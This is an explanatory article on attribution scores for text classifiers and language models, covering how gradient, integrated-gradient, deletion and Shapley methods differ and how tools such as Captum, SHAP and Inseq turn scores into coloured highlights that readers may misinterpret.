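# Highlighting text by attribution score: colour, concentration and what readers infer

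## What an attribution score says about a word

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of several classes. A sentiment classifier, for example, estimates the probability that a film review is negative. Attribution methods divide the credit for one such output among the words of the text, giving each word a number called its attribution score. Software usually displays these scores as coloured highlights, with stronger colour for higher scores. Developers use the highlights to find faults in a model. People affected by a decision may use them to dispute it or to judge how far to rely on it.

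The meaning of a strong colour depends on the method used to compute the score. The common methods measure different quantities, and some can give a word a high score even when the output would have been the same without it.

### From text to output

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. In an example from *DePass* (2025), a paper on an attribution method of that name, "Catalonia" becomes "Catal" and "onia". The model then converts each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and the rest of its computation is arithmetic on those lists.

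A classifier outputs one score per class, while a large language model such as Llama outputs one score for every token that could come next. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe how the model produces a token from the text so far, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. Each generated token has its own attribution map, so a forty-token answer has forty maps. Such a model can classify a review by generating the word "Negative", and Huang and Chan show the map for just that step.

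Anyone who computes an attribution has to choose the one number it explains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods with a reporting checklist, puts this choice first on the checklist. For a classifier, the number might be the probability of the predicted class or the logit, the raw score from which that probability is computed. For language models, Sarpong and Commey regard the matter as open, since the target could be one token's logit, the probability of a whole sequence or the correctness of the answer, and the units that receive credit could be anything from a piece of a word to a retrieved document.

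Take the sentence "The plot is dull and slow, but the acting is great." Suppose that a classifier predicts "negative" and that an attribution method returns these invented scores towards that class:

| The | plot | is | dull | and | slow | but | the | acting | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.22 |

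A positive score means that the word pushed the output towards "negative", and a negative score means that it pushed the output away from "negative", as "great" did. The signs depend on which class is being explained, so in a model with only these two classes, explaining the same output in terms of "positive" would flip every sign.

The eleven scores sum to 0.40. If the classifier gives a blank text a 0.50 probability of being negative and this sentence 0.90, the scores account for exactly the difference. Researchers call this property completeness, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats it as what gives a score's size and sign meaning. Completeness lets a reader interpret 0.32 as a share of a known total, rather than only as a larger score than 0.20.

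### Four families of methods

Gradients are the cheapest scores to compute. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one number in the input changed by a tiny amount:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for the text $x$, and $x_i$ is one of the numbers that represent the text. A common variant multiplies the gradient by $x_i$. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens, but it gives one for every number in every embedding, so each token's hundreds of gradients have to be combined into one score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the two usual ways of doing this, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). The mean keeps the sign, but the L2 norm loses it because it is never negative.

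Without the signs, a display of the example would rank "great" as the second strongest word, just ahead of "slow", without showing that it counted against the prediction. Huang and Chan's own method for language models instead sets negative contributions to zero, which would make "great" look as irrelevant as "is".

Gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. The output of a classifier that is already confident may have levelled off in the same way, and its gradients can then be close to zero for the words that made it confident.

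Integrated gradients are a repair for this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input $x'$, for text typically an embedding of all zeros, and move in a straight line to the real input, collecting gradients on the way:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for $x_i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. In practice a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calls. The integral includes the steep part of the curve, so in the plateau example the method returns the full 0.993. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, provided that one adds the numbers within each embedding instead of averaging them.

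Deletion, also called occlusion, needs no calculus. Run the model again without the word and record the drop:

$$\text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } i)$$

A word's deletion effect is the change in the model's output when that word is removed. Measuring it takes one extra run of the model per word and requires no access to the model's internals. The deletion effects of the words in a text need not add up to any particular total.

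Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to split a team's winnings fairly. Treat the words as the team. Start from a blank text, add the words one at a time in random order, and note how far the output moves when a given word arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, write it as

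$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right]$$

where $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders of the $n$ words, $P_i^R$ is the set of words that come before word $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the output with only those words present, measured from its level on the blank text. The values sum to the whole output so measured, so Shapley values have completeness too. The price is the number of runs. Eleven words have 2,048 subsets, which a computer can work through. Thirty words have more than a billion, and software then falls back on a random sample of orders.

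The deletion effect is the part of this average that measures the change in the model's output when the word is added last. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that it has a weight of $1/n$, so in the example the deletion effect of "dull" would have a weight of one eleventh in its Shapley value. The remaining weight goes to the effects of adding "dull" to texts that are missing other words too. The same paper covers attention weights, which a transformer uses to mix information between tokens and which many displays have used as scores. Except in a degenerate case, raw attention weights are not the Shapley values of any game.

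Every method here except the plain gradient needs some stand-in for a missing word, such as a zero embedding, a mask token or a typical replacement, and the choice can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average-input baseline changed the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input. A sentence with a word removed may also be unlike anything in the training data, so part of a deletion effect may reflect the model's response to unfamiliar input. Sarpong and Commey also report a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that such methods disagree mostly because they measure different things, which seems right. A reader who sees a single coloured sentence with no mention of the method can't tell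 what the colours measure.

### From tokens to words

Readers want colours on words, but the methods return scores for tokens. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the SHAP values of a word's tokens, which preserves completeness. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. *Learning to Explain* (2026) instead takes the highest score among a word's tokens. That suits its purpose, a comparison with words that people had marked, but the word scores no longer add up to the same total as the token scores, and a word whose score is divided among several tokens looks weaker than it would under a sum.

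A designer can also score the whole word as one unit. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, show that this score need not equal the sum of the scores of the word's tokens. They use the phrase "raining cats and dogs", with "raining" split into "rain" and "-ing". If a model adds 1 to its output for heavy rain only when all five tokens are present, each token gets a Shapley value of 0.2. "Raining" then gets 0.4 if its tokens' scores are added, or 0.2 if it takes the highest of them. If "raining" is instead treated as one of four whole words, it gets 0.25. All three figures are valid, so Sarpong and Commey want authors to report how they grouped tokens, along with any clipping, rescaling or removal of signs before display.

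### The same scores from opposite models

The phrase about the rain also shows a more serious problem than rounding, because a group of words produces the effect together and the method has to split it between them. For example, two very small models might look only for the words "dull" and "slow". Model A outputs 1 if the text contains at least one of them, and 0 otherwise. Model B outputs 1 only if the text contains both.

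"Dull" and "slow" can be added in either order. In model A, the first word added moves the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.5. In model B, the first word adds nothing and the second moves the output from 0 to 1, so each word again averages 0.5. The other nine words of the sentence never change either output, so they get zero and don't affect these averages.

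| | Model A: "dull" or "slow" | Model B: "dull" and "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one of them | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deletion effect of each word | 0 | 1 |

The highlights would be identical. Delete "dull" and model A still outputs 1, because "slow" is there, while model B drops to 0.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the case of model A to object to deletion. When either of two inputs would be enough on its own, deletion gives both of them zero, although both matter. That objection is fair, but a reader who takes a score of 0.5 to mean that the output depends on the word will also be wrong about model A. Deletion scores have another problem: they total 0 in model A and 2 in model B, although the output to be explained is 1 in both.

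Integrated gradients do no better than Shapley values at distinguishing model A from model B. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when their word is present and 0 when it is absent, model A is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ and model B is the product $x_1 x_2$. With a blank text as the baseline, integrated gradients give each word 0.5 in both models. The plain gradient at the full sentence is 0 for each word in A and 1 in B, which agrees with deletion. Sarpong and Commey use the product to show that the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline already contains "dull", integrated gradients give all the credit to "slow".

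A score for the pair of words distinguishes the models. It is the output with both words, minus the output with each word alone, plus the output with neither. Model A gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which indicates redundancy, and model B gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which indicates that the words work only together. Colouring the background of single words cannot show this score.

Real networks contain both patterns. Zheng and colleagues describe a network's output as a sum of AND effects, which disappear if any word in a group is removed, and OR effects, which disappear only when every word in the group is removed. Their OR example is "This movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective alone can make the sentiment negative. They prove that the Shapley value splits each effect evenly among the words in its group. In the review, the 0.20 on "slow" could therefore be an effect of its own,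 or half of a joint effect of 0.40 that it shares with "dull". Deleting "slow" would lower the output by 0.20 if the effect is its own and by 0.40 if it shares an AND effect, but would not change the output if it shares an OR effect.

Ranking words by score can also give a different order from ranking them by how much deleting each one changes the output. If model A adds a bonus of 0.1 for the word "plot", then "plot" scores 0.1 and "dull" scores 0.5, but deleting "plot" changes the output and deleting "dull" does not.

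The pair test also works outside toy models. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studied typed decision models, which take a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option. He ran exact calculations over subsets of the input for single decisions. Interaction scores detected redundant evidence even when the model's interface rounded probabilities to two decimals.

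### Three claims in one colour

Someone who sees "dull" in strong red may infer that the word changed the output, which is a claim about the model. They may instead infer that the word is evidence that the label is true, which is a claim about the review, or that the word sums up the text.

A fair summary of the example sentence has to include "plot", "acting" and "great", which score 0.04, −0.03 and −0.22. A display that colours only the positive scores would show "dull" and "slow", and a reader who took those words for a summary would conclude that the reviewer had nothing good to say.

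A word can influence a model's prediction without being evidence for it when the model has learned something it should not have. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invent a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and complains only that it is too short. Their imaginary classifier labels the review negative because "Iran" was correlated with negative reviews in its training data, and replacing the word with "Hawaii" would flip the prediction. A good attribution method should give "Iran" a high score because the word changed the output, even though it is no evidence that the reviewer disliked the film. The method scores words towards the predicted class in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong.

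Sometimes the reason for a label is that a word is missing. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes a task with two classes of sentence, one containing the name "John" and one with a random word in its place. Only the presence or absence of "John" determines the label, and a model can learn the task perfectly. The attribution method in the experiment could score only words in the text, so it could not mark the absence of "John" in the second class. The average map for that class was flatter, with its highest points at the beginning and end of the sentences and around the replaced word. Those highlights would not show a reader the evidence for the label.

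### The purposes people see in marked text

Jacovi and Goldberg draw on social science to explain why readers take a coloured word for a summary, even though the method was not designed to produce one. People explain behaviour by tracing a chain of causes (causal attribution) and by ascribing beliefs and goals to whoever acted (social attribution). They do this with more than just people. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants ascribed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes.

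Readers may treat marked text the same way, because in ordinary life people mark text for a reason, though marks made for different reasons look the same. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, list some of the reasons identified in earlier research: to memorise a passage one might forget, to condense a text for later reading, to pick out an example, or to flag a contradiction or a surprise.

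Jacovi and Goldberg write about rationales, selections that either include or exclude each word. They list eight claims that someone could make about a rationale and group them under two purposes, and the third claim falls under both.

| Claim about the marked words | Purpose |
|---|---|
| They support the decision | Evidence |
| The choice of words came after the decision | Evidence |
| They are enough to reach the decision | Evidence and summary |
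| The choice of words ignored the decision | Summary |
| The choice of words came before the decision | Summary |
| They hold all the information behind the decision | Summary |
| The pattern of marks is enough, whatever the words | Neither |
| They explain nothing | Neither |

"Evidence" here means support for what the model decided, which is weaker than evidence that the label is true.

They criticised a popular design in which one component selects words and another predicts from those words alone. They argue that this design guarantees none of the first six claims, even though the selected words count as a faithful rationale by the usual standard, because the predictor receives nothing else. The selector can determine the prediction itself and then pass on words that will produce it. In their example, a hypothetical selector reduces a long, mixed review of a book holder to the word "nice",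 which gives the predictor little basis for any answer but "positive".

Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the pattern of marks alone could predict the decision, by giving a separate classifier the positions of the marks without any words. For one selection system, the classifier was right on 69% of IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, and on 41% of AG News articles, where chance is 25%. For another system, it was barely above chance on some datasets. They grant that this does not prove the predictors used the pattern, but it does show that the information was available to them.

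Their remedy reverses the order, so that the model decides on the full text before a selector picks words. A check then confirms that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. This justifies the claims in the "evidence" group, but the selected words are no longer presented as a summary of the text.

Attribution scores follow half of that recipe, since the method computes them for an output that the model produced from the whole text, but they don't include the check. If a display marks only "dull", a developer can test whether that word is enough by running the model on it alone. Model A would pass this test and model B would fail, even though the scores are the same in both. The eight claims are a conceptual list, and experiments are needed to find out which of them readers adopt.

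### Causal statements that the scores do not support

Even someone who keeps to the claim about the model can overstate it. Schuff and colleagues note that people often read scores causally, as a promise that changing a high-scoring token will alter the model's behaviour more than changing a low-scoring one. Sarpong and Commey list three statements from published applied papers that, in their view, no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions about how the data came about. Carried over to the review, they run roughly as follows:

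- "Dull" caused the negative prediction.
- Changing "dull" by one unit would change the prediction by its score, 0.32.
- "Dull" matters more than "slow" for the underlying phenomenon, in this case whether people dislike a film.

Their verdict is a little too broad for deletion. A deletion effect is the change in this model's output when someone replaces the word with a particular stand-in. That is a causal fact, but only about one model, one text and one edit. If the 0.32 on "dull" is a deletion effect, then removing the word in that way lowers the output by 0.32, but we still don't know what would happen if the reviewer had written "slow-burning" instead. If the 0.32 is a Shapley value or an integrated gradient, even the claim about removing the word may be false, as it is in model A.

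No attribution method can support the last statement on the list, because it is about films and their audiences, while the scores come from a model that may have learned its associations from the wrong reviews. Testing whether dullness puts audiences off more than slowness does would require a study of audiences.

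## Mapping scores to colours

Attribution methods return numbers, which a display has to turn into colours. This can take up to seven steps: software can combine token scores into word scores, keep or drop the sign, scale the numbers, clip the extreme ones, apply a curve, pick a hue, and draw it behind the text. Readers rarely see these steps, but any of them can make a word stand out or fade while its score stays the same.

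The review from the previous section, "The plot is dull and slow, but the acting is great", works as a test case. Its largest invented scores towards "negative", in magnitude, were 0.32 for "dull", −0.22 for "great" and 0.20 for "slow".

### Choosing the unit and the sign

A display can colour a word by the sum of its tokens' scores, as the previous section described:

$$s_w = \sum_{t \in w} s_t$$

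The same sum works for longer units. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets a developer colour a prompt by token, word, sentence, line or paragraph. The tool adds up the scores in each unit and rescales the colours to the totals. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model recommends quiche Lorraine to someone who can't eat eggs. Colouring by sentence leads the developer to a worked example about onion soup in the prompt. According to the example's analysis, the diner dislikes onions, but the next line recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copying mistake. That line would have been harder to find among hundreds of separately coloured tokens.

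Colouring larger units also loses detail. In the review, the word scores before the comma add up to 0.58 and those after it to −0.18. The colour of "great" is 69% as strong as that of "dull" when each word is coloured separately, but when each clause gets a single colour, the praise for the acting is only 31% as strong as the complaint.

Length also affects how important a segment looks, because many small scores can add up to a high total in a long segment, which also covers more of the page. Tenney and colleagues accept that long segments will look more important than their scores imply. They found this a minor problem in their own examples, where punctuation and common short words had low scores, but they describe that check as anecdotal.

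A more extreme case appears in SHAP's *text plot*, the guide to the text display in the SHAP software. To save runs of the model, SHAP may leave a stretch of text unsplit and give it a single score. In a film review in the guide, one stretch of 82 tokens scores 1.306, the highest in that text, so it appears as a solid block of colour. Its score averages about 0.016 per token. The word "ran" in the same review scores −0.396, roughly 25 times as much per token in the other direction. Clicking on the block shows "1.306 / 82", but to a reader who doesn't click, half a paragraph seems to be full of evidence.

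The designer then chooses whether to colour the signed score $s$, its size $|s|$, or only its positive part, $\max(s, 0)$. When a word has several tokens, the result can depend on whether their scores are added before or after the signs are dropped. For example, tokens with scores of 0.20 and −0.15 give 0.05 if the scores are added first and 0.35 if the signs are dropped first, so the same word can look either irrelevant or decisive.

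### Scaling

Scaling sets which score gets full colour. If $m$ is that score, the scaled value is

$$a_i = \frac{s_i}{m}$$

Per-text scaling sets $m$ to the largest absolute score in the same text. Fixed scaling uses one constant for every text. A third option divides each score by the sum of the scores in the text, so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose the same classifier also reads "The film opens on Friday" and the method gives the words scores of 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.00 and 0.03, which add up to 0.05. If a blank text has a 0.50 probability of being negative, as before, this sentence has a probability of 0.55, so the classifier is close to undecided. The table shows how strongly some of the words are coloured, as a percentage of full colour.

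| Score that gets full colour | dull | great | slow | Friday | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the same text | 100 | 69 | 63 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.32 for every text | 100 | 69 | 63 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 for every text | 32 | 22 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of the scores in the text | 80 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 20 |

With per-text scaling, "Friday" is highlighted as strongly as "dull". A reader who sees both sentences cannot tell that the score for "Friday" is less than a tenth of the score for "dull", or that no word in the "Friday" sentence had much effect on the model's output. With a fixed maximum of 0.32, "Friday" gets about 9% of the full colour strength, which is barely visible on a white page. This represents its influence fairly, but is less useful to a developer who wants to know why a neutral sentence leans towards "negative" at all, because the only clue is so faint.

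Fixed scaling seems the better default for readers who will see more than one text, perhaps with a button to brighten a faint text, but it requires choosing a constant. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, divided all their SHAP values by 0.405, the largest in their data, to use the full colour range. With that constant, "dull" would get 79%. A maximum chosen this way can depend on one unusual word, which then makes every other text paler, and a later text may contain a higher score.

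SHAP's text display uses per-text scaling for a single text but one shared maximum for several texts plotted together. A word's colour can therefore depend on which other texts are plotted with it. The block of 82 tokens would have full colour if its review were plotted alone. In the guide, it appears with two other reviews, one of which contains the film title "Life Stinks". SHAP gives "Stinks" a score of −2.169, so the block's colour falls to 60%. A developer who wants a fixed maximum can plot each text separately and set the maximum with the documented `cmax` parameter. In a copy of SHAP's plotting code hosted on Hugging Face, `cmax` has no effect on several texts plotted together, because the code recalculates the maximum from their scores.

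Dividing scores by their sum often made highlights invisible in a tool released in August 2025. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) split a language model's internal representation into parts and looked for the information that each part carries. Their web application highlights the tokens that a given part depends on, using integrated gradients with ten steps, and divides each score by the total for the text. The scores were often spread fairly evenly over many tokens, so each received only a small share of the total. A hundred tokens with equal scores would get 1% each.

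Huang and Hahn added an option to multiply all the scores by the same factor, which is 20 in one of their published figures and about 10 in another. With a factor of 20, any token with more than 5% of the total gets full colour, so a token with 6% looks the same as one with 60%. Per-text scaling has the opposite problem, because it would give full colour to every token in a text of a hundred tokens with equal scores.

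Signed scores cause a further problem for this method because they can cancel. If "great" had scored −0.60 instead of −0.22, the scores in the review would have summed to 0.02, and "dull" would have been assigned 16 times full colour. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores avoids this. That sum is 0.90 in the original review, so "dull" gets 36% of full colour.

### Clipping and gamma

A colour can't be stronger than full, so the software has to clip anything beyond the maximum:

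$$a_i = \max\left(-1, \min\left(1, \frac{s_i}{m}\right)\right)$$

Some designers set $m$ below the largest score so that one extreme word doesn't make the rest look blank. If $m$ is 0.20 in the review, "dull", "great" and "slow" all appear at full strength, and "dull" no longer stands out from the other two.

Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch models, applies an automatic rule of this kind when it displays time series. By default, the highest values that together hold 2% of the total attribution get full colour, and the smallest of these values sets the scale. The rule suits a recording with thousands of points, but it would have no effect on the review, where "dull" alone holds 36% of the total.

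Captum's text display does not scale scores. It clips them to the range from −1 to 1 and colours the result. This is harmless when the scores are shares of a probability, but scores computed on logits can be much larger. In a review of a Mel Brooks film in the SHAP guide, "But" scores 2.49, "lovable" 2.385, "impressive" 2.222, "is" 1.676 and "still," 1.319. SHAP would draw "still," at 53% of full colour, while Captum would draw all five words in the same full green.

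After clipping, many displays could apply a curve, controlled by an exponent called gamma:

$$\text{saturation}_i = \left(\frac{|s_i|}{\text{maximum}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

When gamma is 1, the colour is proportional to the score. A gamma below 1 strengthens the colour of low-scoring words, and a gamma above 1 weakens it. Gamma doesn't change the ranking of the words or the colour of words that score zero or the maximum. With per-text scaling, the words in the review get the following colours, again in percentages of full colour.

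| Word | Score | Gamma 0.5 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.32 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| great | −0.22 | 83 | 69 | 47 |
| slow | 0.20 | 79 | 63 | 39 |
| but | 0.06 | 43 | 19 | 4 |
| plot | 0.04 | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| acting | −0.03 | 31 | 9 | 1 |
| The, and, the | 0.01 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| is, is | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the exponent gamma is 0.5, the model seems to draw on many small influences, and "but" seems to matter almost half as much as "dull". When gamma is 2, only two or three adjectives seem to matter. The share of the eleven words' total saturation that falls on "dull" is 24% at gamma 0.5, 36% at 1 and 52% at 2. An observer could conclude that the model relies on many words or on few, depending only on the exponent.

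Gamma can also undo part of the effect of a fixed scale. With a maximum of 0.32, "Friday" gets 9% of full colour when gamma is 1 and 31% when gamma is 0.5.

Tenney and colleagues' tool lets a developer adjust the colour intensity to pick out the strongest segments, or to increase the contrast when the scores are spread thinly across many segments. That is reasonable for someone who is exploring and knows the setting, but a screenshot in a report needs the setting written beside it.

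### One hue or two

A one-hue scale runs from white to a single strong colour. A two-hue scale has white in the middle and a different colour at each end, so it can show sign as well as size. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, uses a one-hue purple scale for methods whose scores have no sign, such as the gradient norm, and a two-hue scale from red to green for signed methods.

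The tutorial also shows what a reader can miss in a one-hue display. It starts from the phrase "a sometimes tedious film" and replaces "tedious" with "exciting". The classifier switches from negative to positive with high confidence. The signed maps change substantially, but the purple map of gradient norms hardly changes. Someone comparing only the purple maps would learn that the adjective mattered in both versions, but not that it supported a different class in each.

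Signed scores need two hues, and a designer who uses only one should tell readers that the sign isn't shown. The two hues are hard to tell apart near white, though. At gamma 1, "acting" has 9% of the opposing hue, and few people could identify it. Lowering gamma to 0.5 raises this to 31%, which makes a score of −0.03 visible as counter-evidence, though it might only be noise.

### What red and green stand for

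Many people associate green with good and red with bad, but the colours in an attribution display usually mean something else, and the meaning varies between tools. Captum uses green for a positive score and red for a negative one. SHAP uses red for text that raises the model's output and blue for text that lowers it. The sign of a word's score also depends on which class the developer chose to explain, so "dull" and "great" can each appear in green, red or blue.

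| Display | Class being explained | dull | great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | negative | green | red |
| Captum | positive | red | green |
| SHAP | negative | red | blue |
| SHAP | positive | blue | red |

Only the second row fits the common assumption that green means praise. The first row explains the class the model predicted, so green marks words that support the prediction, including the insult. A reader who expects good words to be green would think the model had misread both adjectives.

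Captum's legend labels its three coloured squares "Negative", "Neutral" and "Positive", which describe the sign of the score. In a sentiment classifier, "negative" and "positive" are also the names of the classes. When the explained class is "negative", a word that supports it, such as "dull", is highlighted in green, which the legend labels "Positive". The table that contains the text has a column for the class being explained, but the reader has to notice it and work out what the colours mean for that class.

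A user can also change what the colours mean without changing the colours. The Learning Interpretability Tool's *Components and Features* page describes how to select a different class and see which words would encourage the model to predict it. For generated text, Tenney and colleagues' tool similarly lets the user supply an answer that the model didn't give. The map then shows what would make the model produce that answer, rather than why it produced its own.

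Giving each class its own hue removes most of the confusion. LIME is a method that runs the model on many copies of a text with words removed, then fits a simple linear model to the results. Its notebook display uses blue and orange for the two classes of a two-class model, so "dull" has the colour of "negative" whichever class the developer asks about. This works less well with ten classes, because a word that counts against one class doesn't necessarily count for any particular other class. The best option then may be one hue for the chosen class and grey for evidence against it.

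### Paint behind legible text

The last step draws the colour behind the word. A simple method mixes the full hue $H$ with the white of the page $W$ in proportion to the saturation:

$$C = (1 - \text{saturation}) \cdot W + \text{saturation} \cdot H$$

Captum instead lowers the lightness of the colour on a scale where 100 is white and 0 is black. For a clipped score $a$, the background has

$$\text{lightness} = \begin{cases} 100 - 50a & \text{if } a > 0 \\ 100 - 40|a| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

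with the result rounded to a whole number. "Dull" at 0.32 has a lightness of 84, a pale green. "Friday" at 0.03 has 99, and no one would see it.

The text on top has to stay legible. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard for web pages, set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. The ratio is

$$\frac{Y_{\text{lighter}} + 0.05}{Y_{\text{darker}} + 0.05}$$

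where $Y$ is the relative luminance of a colour, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Captum always uses black text. On its strongest green the ratio works out at about 11.7, and on its strongest red at about 5.5, so both pass. Black text on pure blue would have a ratio of only 2.4, and the words with the highest scores would be the hardest to read. Mixing that blue half and half with white raises the ratio to 6.4, but the designer then has only half the range of blues to show differences between scores.

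By the same calculation, Captum's strongest red (score −1) is much darker than its strongest green (score 1), with a luminance of 0.23 against 0.53. In greyscale print, a word with a score of −0.45 would look almost the same as a word with a score of 1.

Red–green scales for signed scores can be hard to read for colour-blind people and for anyone with a black-and-white printer. Among people of northern European descent, about one man in twelve and one woman in two hundred has some form of red–green colour blindness. Many of them will have trouble telling the two ends of the scale apart, especially in pale shades. Captum and the Learning Interpretability Tool both use such scales. Blue with orange or blue with red is safer. A designer can also mark negative scores with a second cue, such as a dotted underline, so that the sign doesn't depend on hue.

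Colour scales also need checking on dark screens. Captum gives a word with a score of zero a solid white background, which is invisible on a white page but would appear as a bright box on a dark one. SHAP's scale is transparent in the middle, so the page shows through behind a word that scores near zero. The copy of the plotting code on Hugging Face sets the background of each word but not the colour of its letters. The letters take their colour from the page, so white letters may end up on a highlight that the designer tested only with black ones.

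A reader can't tell any of these choices from the colours alone, so a display needs a legend. For the review, it might read: "Blue words pushed the model towards 'negative', orange words towards 'positive'. Full colour means a score of 0.32 in every text." It should also name the attribution method, for the reasons given in the previous section. Under per-text scaling, the legend must give each text's maximum, which would be 0.03 for "The film opens on Friday". That number is a useful warning but is easy to overlook next to a brightly coloured word.

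### What the common tools do by default

The main packages differ in scaling and hue. Inseq, a toolkit for attributing generated text, took its plotting code from SHAP. DIANNA, a smaller Python package, has its own text display.

| Tool | Score that gets full colour | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, text display | 1 | green | red |
| SHAP | largest absolute score among the texts shown together | red | blue |
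| Inseq | largest score among the attributions shown together | red | blue |
| Learning Interpretability Tool, signed methods | 1 | green | red |
| Learning Interpretability Tool, gradient norm | 1 | purple | no negative scores |
| DIANNA | 1 | red | blue |

A maximum of 1 means different things in different rows. In the Learning Interpretability Tool, the signed methods return scores between −1 and 1, and the gradient norm returns scores between 0 and 1, so the colour range fits the scores. Captum and DIANNA colour whatever numbers the developer passes to them. If nobody rescales the review's scores first, "dull" is pale green in Captum and pale red in DIANNA, both at 32%, while SHAP shows it in full red. In a sentence plotted alone, "Friday" has no visible highlight in Captum but is full red in SHAP.

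LIME also colours the background of the words, as Tenney and colleagues note in their survey of earlier displays. The shapiq package, which scores groups of words as well as single words, follows SHAP's convention of red for positive and blue for negative. Red therefore means "raises the output" in four of these packages and "lowers the output" in two. Someone who moves from Captum to SHAP has to reverse the meaning of red, and they could not learn this from a screenshot.

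The tools also differ in how easily a reader can find the score behind a colour. SHAP shows a word's score when the reader clicks on it, and draws a bar above the text that shows each word's contribution as a length. According to the SHAP guide, this bar gives much more quantitative information than the colours do. Inseq prints a grid instead of colouring running text. Input tokens run down the side and generated tokens along the top, and each cell contains the score as well as the colour, so readers don't have to estimate the score from the shade. A grid suits generated text because every output token has its own attribution map.

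*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that runs Inseq's methods and shows the result as an interactive heatmap, with an explanation written by a second model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates rated the heatmap and two other kinds of display. The heatmap had the lowest median in the study for ease of use, 3 out of 5. The low rating could be due to the grid layout, the colours or the difficulty of the subject, since the students weren't comparing colour scales.

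### Experiments on reading colour

Visualisation researchers have studied how people read quantities from colour, mostly on maps and charts. In *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, Schloss and colleagues (2019) tested which colours people expect to stand for larger amounts, and whether the background changes that expectation. People expected darker colours to mean more when the colours didn't appear to vary in opacity, but tended to expect this of more opaque colours when they did.

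Readers expect both darker and more opaque colours to mean larger amounts. On a white page these expectations agree, because a stronger highlight is both darker and more opaque. This supports the ordinary white-to-colour scale. On a dark page they can conflict, because a bright transparent highlight gets lighter as it gets more opaque. Schloss and colleagues found that the opacity expectation could then cancel or even outweigh the darkness expectation. For scales that have to work on any background, they recommend avoiding colours that look as if they vary in opacity and using darker colours for larger amounts. SHAP's transparent scale doesn't follow that advice. However, the advice is based on colour maps without words on them, so it doesn't account for dark highlights making dark letters harder to read.

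Captum's red at −1 is darker than its green at 1, so if people expect darker to mean more, they may judge a word at −1 to be stronger than a word at 1. This prediction is based on the map experiments and would need to be tested on text.

*Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques* (Strobelt et al., 2016) reports crowdsourced experiments on nine common ways of marking words, alone and in pairs, to see which made the marked words stand out. Larger type worked best on its own, and some pairs of techniques interfered with each other. These results concern finding the marked words, but readers of an attribution display also have to compare scores. A reader who has found "dull" and "slow" still has to judge that one score is 0.32 and the other 0.20. Because techniques can interfere, it makes sense to test any second cue for a score's sign together with the colours. An underline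 that is clear on white, for example, may be hard to see on dark blue.

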